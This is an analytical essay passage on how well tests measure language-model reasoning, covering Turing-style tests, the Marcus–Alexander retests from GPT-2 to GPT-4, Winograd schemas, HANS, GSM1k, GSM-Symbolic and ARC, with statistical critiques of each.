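Jones and Bergen accept that their test measures how humanlike a system seems and doesn't directly measure intelligence. But they deny that simple tricks could explain the whole result, because a model had to seem more human than a real person whom the judge could see alongside it. That makes the test harder, but it doesn't show what the model was better at. If judges decide mostly by style, a model can win by having the more convincing style. The judges weren't just guessing, since they picked the human over ELIZA in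 77 percent of games. People are evidently harder to fool with a 1960s chatbot than the story of Weizenbaum's secretary suggests.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish judges would detect a language model because it would have to cope with their language and culture. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so the model passed, though the sample was small. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listened to spoken dialogues and were right about 73 percent of the time. A system's voice can therefore still give it away, but neither a strange voice nor a missing full stop shows how well it reasons.

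### Whether the record counts against language models

Most of these judges had only a few minutes and asked friendly questions, and some didn't know that a machine might be involved. Under those conditions people often credit a program with understanding it lacks, so a pass is weak evidence that the program can reason.

The early programs didn't pass any demanding tests, so these cases don't show that such tests are just as unreliable. Weizenbaum noticed that ELIZA's replies deteriorated quickly when a user stopped playing the patient. At the first Loebner contest, computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people. An ELIZA-like program that passed hours of hostile questioning by experts would give us good reason to distrust that kind of test as well, but none has done so.

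The early chatbots are also a poor guide to how a language model works. Weizenbaum could explain any of ELIZA's replies by pointing to the rule that produced it, and his readers could check that the rule involved no reasoning. Nobody can yet do this for GPT-4.5, whose behaviour comes from billions of weights that no programmer set by hand. That alone is no reason to credit it with intelligence. In his 1962 article, Weizenbaum quoted the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's warning that people tend to see intelligence in any process they don't understand. But without such an explanation, someone who calls a language model a bigger ELIZA is guessing about how it works, and people having been fooled by ELIZA is no evidence for that guess.

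The judges tended to be swayed by a convincing manner, but this matters much less when a question has a definite answer. If Ann has one trophy left, "one" is correct, however human or mechanical the reply sounds.

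## What retests of failed questions showed, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

You can test successive AI systems with the same question if it has a definite answer. People have done this with the questions Gary Marcus wrote to expose weaknesses in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he and Scott Alexander have argued about the results since 2022. Alexander expects new failures to disappear as the old ones did. Marcus thinks later models can answer his old questions and still have the fault those questions exposed.

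### The questions for GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million websites. It did not build in any rules of grammar or facts about objects, space or time. In his January 2020 article for The Gradient, Marcus therefore treated GPT-2 as a test of an idea he associated with the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience.

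He granted that GPT-2 wrote fluently and kept to its subject. But when he described putting one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It could complete "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and it did equally well with Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. When he tried five places that people presumably write about less, it gave a sensible answer only once. Its answer was Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg.

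Those errors may show only that GPT-2 hadn't learned where Mykonos is. Another prompt stated that a man comes from Delphi and that Delphi is in Greece, and GPT-2 had to name the language he most likely speaks. In three tries it named Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. This is better evidence of bad reasoning, because the prompt gave the location. It also shows that GPT-2's answer to the same question could change from one try to the next.

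Marcus concluded that Locke's idea had so far failed the test and that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches".

### GPT-3 and the 157 runs

GPT-3 came out a few months later with 175 billion weights. That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model still had "a poor grasp of reality". OpenAI hadn't given them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, who had it, ran their questions.

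Marcus and Davis published all their results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They gave GPT-3 about 80 questions, most of them twice, once at a setting that always gives the most probable continuation and once at a setting that chooses partly at random. Of the 157 runs, they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

They called these numbers "essentially meaningless", and they were right. They had written the questions to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They threw out every question that the game answered reasonably and didn't record how many there were, so GPT-3 might have answered most of their original questions reasonably.

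GPT-3 often passed a question at one setting and failed it at the other. When the prompt was about moving a dining table wider than the doorway, GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw in one run. In the other, it suggested taking the table apart, which counted as a success. In another prompt, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. One run continued with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. In the other, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which also counted as a success. The magazine article used the failed answer both times.

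Some of the questions were also poor tests of reasoning. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and a story in which somebody tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses has no obvious continuation. In one run, GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because people don't do that in restaurants, but a writer continuing such an odd story might well have written it.

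### Alexander's retest

In June 2022, for *My Bet*, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the exact wording of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. It got five of the nine clearly right and two more arguably right. It got four of the six right, and he gave it half a mark for a fifth, in which a lawyer with stained trousers decides to wear a bathing suit to court. The new version wrote that this was not normal court attire, but suggested ways to excuse it.

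Some of the remaining failures depended on the wording. In one prompt, the speaker leaves some keys in a pub, goes home and begins a sentence with "My keys are now". The new version completed the sentence with "in my purse". Alexander thought this was reasonable, because people usually say "now" about something that has moved. When he asked directly where someone's keys are if they leave them on a table in a bar and go home, the model correctly answered that they are on the table in the bar. The first result therefore looks like a false negative, since the model could work out where the keys were when the prompt clearly asked for their location.

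Alexander wrote that each deficiency Marcus had pointed out "gets corrected within a year or two", but by his own marking the new version scored only between 9.5 and 11.5 out of 15. The full title of his post credited "AI size" with solving the problems, although OpenAI had both made the model larger since GPT-2 and trained it to follow instructions. He couldn't tell from his retest which change had helped.

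### The rerun of all the questions

Marcus replied the next day. He accepted that OpenAI's newer model answered some of his examples correctly, but said the general problems remained with biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, with keeping track of objects and people, and with non sequiturs. He also gave a new example from Davis. Researchers had just found that GPT-3 did better on some tests if they added "Let's think step by step" to the question. On his first try with this phrase, Davis asked when Sally's cow, which had died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 wrote that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the dead one would be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

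Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then ran 80 of their old examples through the newer version, including those that the original had got right. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and eight flawed answers, a success rate of 50 percent, up from 45. They found the new answers less bizarre and the errors subtler, but thought the overall improvement was slight. The newer version also failed some examples that the original had passed. In one prompt, six frogs are on a log, two leave, and then three more join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the newer version answered five.

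A rise of five points is too small to tell us much. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it might be off by chance, is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 157 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 80) ≈ 0.07,

or about seven points. The results therefore fit anything from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about 18. Even this range is only rough, because the formula treats all the runs as independent, and many of the 157 were the same question asked twice.

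The marking was also uncertain. Alexander gave half a mark to an answer about the lawyer. Davis and Marcus received nearly the same answer but failed it because it added that a court might allow a bathing suit in very hot weather. If they had judged four of the 80 answers more harshly, there would have been no rise at all.

In 2020 Marcus and Davis firmly discouraged researchers from using these questions to measure progress. They should have followed that advice themselves, because the rerun's results could have come from a model that had barely changed or from one that had improved a good deal. The rerun did, however, lead them to a real flaw in Alexander's method.

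### Why retesting only the failures exaggerates progress

Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had retested only questions the older model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Retesting only failures can also make an unchanged system appear to improve. Suppose a system has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It fails about 50 of them. If you ask it those 50 again, it gets about 25 right, and you might report that its developers have fixed half its failures. If you also repeat the 50 it got right, it fails about 25 of those, so its total stays about the same.

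The size of this selection effect depends on how much a system's answers vary. A system that always gave the same answer to the same question would fail the same questions again on a retest unless somebody changed it.

Retesting only failed questions can exaggerate progress. Marcus and Davis kept only questions that AI Dungeon had failed, so its score on them was zero. GPT-3 succeeded in 45 percent of its runs on the same questions. This would have looked like impressive progress if AI Dungeon had been an older model, but it already ran on some version of GPT-3. The two versions may have differed, so the selection of failed questions may not explain the whole gap.

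Selection could also explain much of Alexander's result on the six GPT-3 questions. He counted four as repaired, but the original model had already answered two of those, about the dining table and the lemonade, correctly in its other run. An unchanged model with a 45 percent chance of answering each question correctly would get at least four of the six right about a quarter of the time.

His result on the nine GPT-2 questions is harder to dismiss. Marcus had reported that GPT-2 scored about 21 percent on a small benchmark of his. If GPT-2 had a one-in-five chance of getting each of the nine questions right, it would get five or more right only about one time in 50. The newer model was very probably better at these questions than GPT-2, and Marcus agreed.

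### GPT-4 and the published answers

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and one of Alexander's readers soon gave it all 15 prompts. It answered every one correctly. If it had been no better at them than the version of GPT-3 that scored 9.5, it would have had about a one in a thousand chance (0.63¹⁵) of doing so, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

But the questions had been on the internet for years, and one person who read the result suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 on them. Another doubted that GPT-4 would have learned the answers just from reading web pages that showed earlier models getting the questions wrong. However, some of those pages also contained correct answers. Alexander's post included the newer model's correct answers, with ticks beside them, and Marcus and Davis had explained how to get a table through a narrow doorway. A third person changed a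 couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Changing the questions is the right way to check whether it had memorized the answers, but two questions are too few to settle the matter.

GPT-4 also had clearer instructions. The reader told it to complete the prompts in 50 words or fewer, while GPT-2 got only the beginning of a sentence.

### How to find out what repaired a failure

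When a new model correctly answers a question that earlier models failed, it may have improved generally, seen the question in training, been trained by its developers on many questions of that kind, or been lucky. These explanations predict different results on further questions.

| Why the new model got it right | The same question, repeated | New questions of the same kind | Other kinds of question |
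|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Nearly always right | Better than the old model | Better than the old model |
| The question was in its training data | Nearly always right | No better | No better |
| Training aimed at that kind of question | Nearly always right | Better than the old model | No better |
| Chance | Right only sometimes | No better | No better |

A newer model may also do better because its prompt was clearer. Researchers can check this by giving the old model the new wording too. If it then succeeds as often as the new model, the rewording explains the improvement. Alexander reworded some prompts for GPT-3 but reported no results for GPT-2 with the same wording.

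A good retest would therefore use both the old and new models and include the questions that the old one got right. The testers would add new questions and keep them off the internet until they had finished. They would ask each question several times, and the markers wouldn't know which model had written which answer. They would also need roughly 1,600 independent questions for each model, rather than 80, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise in score from 45 to 50 percent.

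Nobody in this exchange did all of that. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of Marcus's, which helps to rule out a planted answer, and Davis and Marcus included questions that had been answered correctly before. Nothing published on the 15 questions shows whether the improvement was general or came from training on sums and puzzles of the same kind, the distinction Marcus cares about most.

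### What GPT-2's mistakes can tell us about GPT-4

Suppose a man fails to read the bottom line of an eye chart, then reads it perfectly a year later. He may have new glasses, in which case his earlier failure is little evidence of how well he sees now. Or he may have memorized the letters, in which case he sees as badly as before and will fail a different chart.

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are all transformers, a type of neural network, and OpenAI trained all three to predict the next word. But GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and it learned from about ten times as much text. The later models also had extra training in following instructions. GPT-2's failures are evidence about GPT-4 only if they came from something the two models share.

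Marcus blamed the models' failures on trying to learn about the world just by predicting words. If he is right, a later model of the same design can pass his old questions only by memorising the answers, and it should fail new questions of the same kind about as often as before. In 2022 he predicted that he and Davis would still easily find failures in GPT-4. But he also allowed that there might be "fewer absolute howlers per attempt", and that breaking the model might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one. A model that was gradually learning to reason would show the same change.

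Finding failures is therefore weak evidence unless you also say how many questions you tried. Suppose a model fails only one in a hundred of the kind of question you ask. If you ask 200, you have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one failure, because 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. Readers who see only that failure can't tell the model from one that fails half the time. Publishing only failures makes progress look smaller than it is, while retesting only failures makes it look larger.

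The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, doubted that each new GPT would avoid all the last one's blunders. Even if it did, he added, this wouldn't show that people use language as GPT does, or that GPT was approaching general intelligence. He is right about both. But if successive models corrected earlier mistakes and could also follow new stories, that would still be evidence against the narrower claim that models of this design can't follow a simple story.

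### How the bets and forecasts turned out

Alexander also made a bet about AI-generated pictures in June 2022. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 tended to include the right things in the wrong arrangement. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor, one of Alexander's readers, thought no system could get such prompts right without a model of the world, and bet him $100 that none would do so by June 2025. Alexander would win if a system produced ten pictures for each of five prompts and got at least one picture right in every detail for at least three of the prompts. This rule was generous, because a system that drew a given scene correctly only one time in five would have an 89 percent chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries.

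Alexander announced after three months that he had won, but a team of professional evaluators gave the system he had used one out of five. They gave DALL-E 3 two out of five in January 2024. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) reported that GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and the judge agreed that he had won.

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered the problem. The prompts had been public for three years, and he pointed out that developers can produce extra training data to fix any known failure. Within a few minutes, he found new prompts that GPT-4o failed. One was for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row. But he also reported that it correctly drew a nightclub scene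 in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. That prompt is about as complicated as the five in the bet but wasn't one of them, so training on those five alone can't explain GPT-4o's success.

Alexander had noticed the same limit. At the end of his post, he described a harder prompt, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, that GPT-4o didn't get quite right. He compared the model to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once. In *Open Thread 390*, he wrote that his post had answered all of Marcus's objections. The post had discussed harder prompts, but not the possibility that developers had trained the model on the published ones. Marcus forecast that failures of this sort would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

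In February 2025, Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, for a table of US states, and it omitted some. Benjamin Todd gave the same questions to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. It listed all 50 states and made none of the errors Marcus had found, which showed that Marcus had tested a model that was no longer among the best. But Todd retested only questions that GPT-4o had failed, so his result has the same selection effect as Alexander's. He also said the table probably still contained other mistakes.

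Marcus and Alexander disagreed more directly about whether AI needs a new approach. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the probability that it does at 90 percent, compared with Alexander's 60. Marcus gave an 80 percent chance, and Alexander 34 percent, that the field would have to include symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to symbols as ordinary computer programs do. Marcus accepted bets on both questions, but nobody can settle them yet because they depend on how the first artificial general intelligence works.

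They may be hard to settle even then. In April 2026 Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, claimed "massive vindication" from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Leaked source code had shown that the tool combined a language model with a large amount of conventional code, including one file with 486 branching points. He called this a change of paradigm. A critic could reply that the language model still mostly determines what program gets written. You can't tell who is right from the number of branching points in a file. A better test would be to run the same model with and without that code and compare the results.

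Other forecasts remain open for different reasons. Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that general intelligence would not arrive by 2029, but Musk didn't reply. Marcus and Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed on a ten-to-one bet that runs until the end of 2027. In 2022 Scott Aaronson asked Marcus to name tasks that even GPT-10 would fail without any new ideas. Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 could follow whole novels and films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and tell us when to laugh. His condition was that GPT-10 must be just like GPT-3, only bigger. Developers have since added so much other training that no model is likely to meet this condition, even if it can do the tasks.

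In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called the most famous problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, used his title to mock the idea that language models only parrot what they have read. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but emphasised that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that it had relied on a symbolic proof checker. He compared it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which hadn't led to much else, and he still thinks current AI isn't trustworthy enough for many uses.

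Alexander doesn't think the models are reliable either. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he wrote that AI is in a certain sense already smart enough for most office jobs, since it can answer questions about quantum physics. But he added that it gets confused, tends to hallucinate and isn't good at acting on its own. He gave an even chance that AI would be able to do 90 percent of such jobs by 2034.

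## What reasoning benchmarks turned out to measure

A benchmark can give stronger evidence than the few dozen questions Marcus and Alexander argued over, most of which Marcus had chosen because a model got them wrong. It has hundreds or thousands of questions, and its designers usually decide in advance which ability they want to measure. On several famous benchmarks, though, models got some answers right by using shortcuts or because they had seen the questions before. Some of the follow-up tests designed to expose this were also flawed.

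### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made up of paired sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If you change "large" to "small", it means the suitcase. The grammar stays the same, so to tell which one it means, you apparently have to know that things don't fit inside smaller things. Levesque named these pairs *Winograd schemas*, after an example in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis.

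The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that always chose the nearest noun would be right about exactly one sentence in each pair, so it would average 50 percent, the same as guessing. Levesque also ruled out sentences with obvious clues. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were carcinogenic," "they" must be the pills, since women can't be carcinogenic. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast," a program could choose the racecar just because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

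Ernest Davis wrote most of the published Winograd schemas. People get about 95 percent of them right, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 percent on 60 similar questions. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), a system first beat chance on the original sentences in 2018, scoring 57.1 percent. By November 2019 the best score was 90.1 percent.

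The systems that succeeded were language models. In the simplest method, a program replaces "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and chooses the sentence to which the model assigns a higher probability. The system that scored 90.1 percent had also trained on WinoGrande, a set of more than 40,000 similar questions written by paid online workers.

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained that system and then tested it on sentences with essential parts missing. Given only "because it is too large" and a choice between the trophy and the suitcase, it should have done no better than chance. It scored 65 percent on fragments like this, so some of them must have contained clues. In one schema, a tree crashes through a roof and the system has to pick which of the two needs to be "repaired". That word is a clue because people often talk about repairing roofs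 and hardly ever about repairing trees.

These clues can't explain most of the system's success. Suppose it found a clue in a fraction *c* of the fragments and guessed the rest. Then

c + (1 − c) / 2 = 0.65,

so c = 0.3. A system that relied only on those clues would have stayed at 65 percent on the full sentences, but this one got about 90 percent.

Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when the system got both sentences of a pair right, which cut its score from 89.7 to 79.4 percent. Across the 136 pairs, this means it gave 28 wrong answers, each in a different pair. In those pairs it must have chosen the same noun for both sentences, ignoring the one word that differed. In the other 108 pairs it correctly changed its answer when the word changed, whereas someone guessing would do so in about 34 of the 136.

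Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the system's apparent common sense came from the extra training. Without that training, none of the six models they tried beat chance on pairs from WinoGrande. But on the original schemas, two of the six got 48 and 58 percent of the pairs right, when guessing would give 25 percent. Those two had learned something useful from ordinary text, although what they learned may have been the schemas themselves, which had been online for years. The text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 also included some of the schemas.

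The challenge's creators accepted that it had failed. Davis and Marcus both helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which concludes that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to because people seem to use it for that. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would only inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques". Kocijan and colleagues now suggest that testers ask open questions about long documents, or question a system interactively, which is much closer to what Dennett wanted.

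"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" is right that a high score didn't establish common sense. But it didn't show that the models had none, and part of its case was that language models made silly mistakes on other tasks, citing Marcus and Davis's tests of GPT-3. A current model's score on the published schemas would be very weak evidence, since the model may have been trained on all of them along with the answers. Davis wrote another 60 in 2015 and hadn't published them by 2022, so those would make a better test.

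### Word overlap in HANS

In MNLI, another common benchmark, a system must decide whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by understanding who paid whom, or by treating a sentence as implying any other sentence made out of its words.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models used this second method, which they called the lexical overlap heuristic. Training on MNLI did little to discourage it, because word overlap gave the right answer in 2,158 training examples and the wrong one in only 261, a success rate of 89 percent. If a system that understood the sentences would be right 97 percent of the time, a right answer on one of these examples multiplies the odds that a system understands, rather than uses the shortcut, by only 0.97/0.89, or about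 1.09.

They therefore wrote a new test called HANS, in which overlap points to the wrong answer half the time. It has 30,000 sentence pairs. For example, a model might have to judge whether "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge". They tested four models, including Google's BERT, which had scored 84 percent on MNLI. All four were nearly always right when overlap pointed to the correct answer, but when it was misleading, they were right less than 10 percent of the time in most cases. BERT was wrong on every pair like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", answering each time that the first sentence implied the second.

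A model that scores about 100 percent on one half of a test and 0 on the other averages 50 percent, the same as a guesser, but a guesser would score about 50 percent on each half. The four models failed nearly every time overlap was misleading, which is strong evidence that they used a consistent wrong rule. Paid online workers who took HANS didn't show this split. They found it harder than MNLI, but they scored 75 percent when overlap gave the right answer and 77 percent when it didn't.

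McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, none of them from HANS itself, and most of the retrained models did very well on HANS. BERT could probably already tell subjects from objects, since it had done well on other tests that required this, but it hadn't learned from MNLI that the difference mattered here. So its earlier failure was weak evidence of what a network of that type could learn.

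The new success is also hard to interpret, because the models may have learned only the new sentence patterns. McCoy and colleagues checked this by leaving some patterns out of the extra training and testing BERT on those. It handled some of them well. But when they left out passive sentences that do imply the second sentence, BERT got every one of them wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from similar passives, all of which were ones that don't. The retrained BERT also improved on another group's test, about comparisons such as which of two animals is nastier, dramatically for short sentences and modestly for long ones.

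The four models are now obsolete. HANS has been public since 2019, so a current model could pass it because it understands the sentences or because it has trained on thousands like them. HANS still provides the clearest case of models passing a benchmark mostly through something other than the ability the benchmark is named for, at least on sentences with overlapping words.

### School mathematics with new questions

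GSM8K, OpenAI's collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, requires only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to two different friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). By June 2024 the top models scored above 95 percent. But OpenAI had published the problems in 2021, and many models had probably been trained on them.

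Scale AI paid people to write a new set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, without any help from AI. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price would earn him $24. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team kept the set as hard as the original by matching the number of steps and the size of the answers. When shown one new problem among four old ones, people picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

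Some models scored lower on the new problems, by up to eight percentage points. These included most of the models in the Phi and Mistral families and several little-known models that had ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. Models that assigned a high probability to the exact text of the old problems tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. The strongest models, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, dropped little or not at all.

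Even the models whose scores dropped kept most of their marks. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell by six points but still solved more than half of the new problems. It therefore kept at least 89 percent of its original score, and memorised answers explain only the six points it lost.

The strongest models' scores didn't drop, perhaps because the models had learned to solve such problems in general, or because their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for the company to have kept the test out of that model's training data alone. This is a good argument that the model hadn't memorised the answers, but a much weaker one against the milder form of contamination, which is long practice on problems of the same type. The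 largest model may have learned more from the same practice.

### Changing the numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) used a less laborious method in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each, then tested 25 models on them. They also made harder versions with two extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of five models got right.

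| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead copy steps from their training data. Their own results on problems with new names and numbers do little to support this. GPT-4o did as well as it had on the original problems, and o1-mini did slightly better. The small models' scores dropped, but by amounts that might be due to chance.

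The original score comes from only 100 questions. For a model that gets 85 percent right, the standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 points, and Phi-3-mini dropped by 4.3. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops statistically significant, but their calculation treated the score on the original questions as exact. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used the study as an example of what can go wrong with such comparisons. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results wouldn't be significant on their critics' assumptions, although they rejected those assumptions. Some rows of their main table may also contain errors. It gives two versions of Llama 3 8B identical scores on the changed questions, down to the margin of error, although the two scored 61 and 74 percent on the originals.

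Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights. They used a method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a statistically significant change in eight models. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20, so some of the changes were probably real. The other 12 models may have dropped too, but by less than a test based on 100 questions can detect.

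They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the old ones, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid. Allowing for this made half of the remaining drops insignificant. A model that understands a problem but adds 4,870 and 3,956 wrongly has made an arithmetic mistake, and that is different from not knowing what to add. (Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked two models and found their addition nearly perfect with numbers of up to four digits, so arithmetic may not explain every drop.)

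The layout of the prompt also mattered. Długosz and colleagues tried four other ways to present the worked examples that come before each question. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the four formats. Phi-2 still had a significant drop when it wrote its solution in English, but not when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so arithmetic errors probably contributed to the drop. A drop with so many possible causes is poor evidence that a model can only copy steps it has seen.

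The column for two added conditions is even harder to interpret, because those problems take more steps. Someone who gets each step right 95 percent of the time will solve 81 percent of four-step problems and 66 percent of eight-step ones, so an imperfect reasoner would also do worse on the longer problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the scores fell faster than the number of steps rose, but they admit that one more condition doesn't always mean exactly one more step.

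### Adding an irrelevant clause

The irrelevant clauses lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

You could defend the models here, because people usually mention things for a reason, and someone who brings up five small kiwis may not want to count them. An answer o1-preview gave to a question about school supplies is harder to defend. The task was to find what Liam should pay now, given this year's prices and the irrelevant fact that prices were 10 percent lower last year, but the model took 10 percent off.

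Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the models had merely misunderstood what the questioner wanted. They put eight worked examples before the question, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution left out. A person who had subtracted the small kiwis because they thought the questioner wanted it would probably stop after seeing these examples. Llama 3 8B did no better with them, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. At least for small models of 2024, misunderstanding does not seem to explain the errors.

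In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retested GPT-4o and also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the retest used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, scores fell by nearly as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked every clause and classified only 117 as truly irrelevant. One of these mentioned that Luis had taken unpaid days off in February, when the question was about a later month. On the questions with those 117 clauses, the models' scores fell by zero to two points, which could be chance.

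Some of the rejected clauses clearly did matter. One stated that three of Qasim's baskets in a basketball game were actually worth two points instead of three. A model that adjusts his total after reading this has understood the question correctly but is marked wrong. If Apple's clauses had the same fault, many of the failures in the original study were false negatives.

The retest doesn't prove that they did. Nobody outside Apple can check its clauses, and the two examples about kiwis and school supplies are clearer than the one about Qasim. Using GPT-5.5 as the judge may also have biased the result, since it may have kept only the clauses that language models easily dismiss. A second model kept 36 percent of the clauses instead of 12, and scores on that larger set didn't fall significantly either, but people would have been better judges. With 117 questions, the retest could easily have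 missed a drop of two or three points, but hardly one of 32, which is how far GPT-4o's score fell in Apple's study. The best reading of both studies is that small models in 2024 were easy to distract, and that models as good as Opus 4.6 mostly aren't when the clause is clearly irrelevant.

### Analogies and coloured grids

An analogy may have several right answers, unlike an arithmetic problem. If "abcd" becomes "abce", most people would change "ijkl" to "ijkm", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologist Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on many such puzzles.

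Martha Lewis, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3's training data had included similar puzzles. They wrote new versions, some with a reordered alphabet. People still did well, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "nose-dived", according to IEEE Spectrum. Lewis thought the models had probably been matching patterns from ordinary puzzles. She added that newer reasoning models might do better.

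Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also required counting. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, you have to locate your letter in a list and count along from it, and language models of the time were bad at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run small programs to do the counting, it did about as well as people.

This reply shows that GPT-4 could find the analogy, at least when it had help with the counting. It doesn't fully answer Lewis and Mitchell, since people managed without a computer, and someone who understands what "next letter" means should be able to apply it to a new alphabet. But it shows that the drop had at least two possible causes. To separate them, a tester could ask the model only which letter comes after "k" in the new alphabet. If it gets that wrong, its failure on the analogy problem is weak evidence that it can't reason by analogy.

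In 2019 the researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test he tried to design so that practice wouldn't help. It consists of grid puzzles like the ones Mitchell's group later used. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret for testing. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 percent on a non-public set, using an enormous amount of computing. Chollet and his collaborators released a harder version a few months later.

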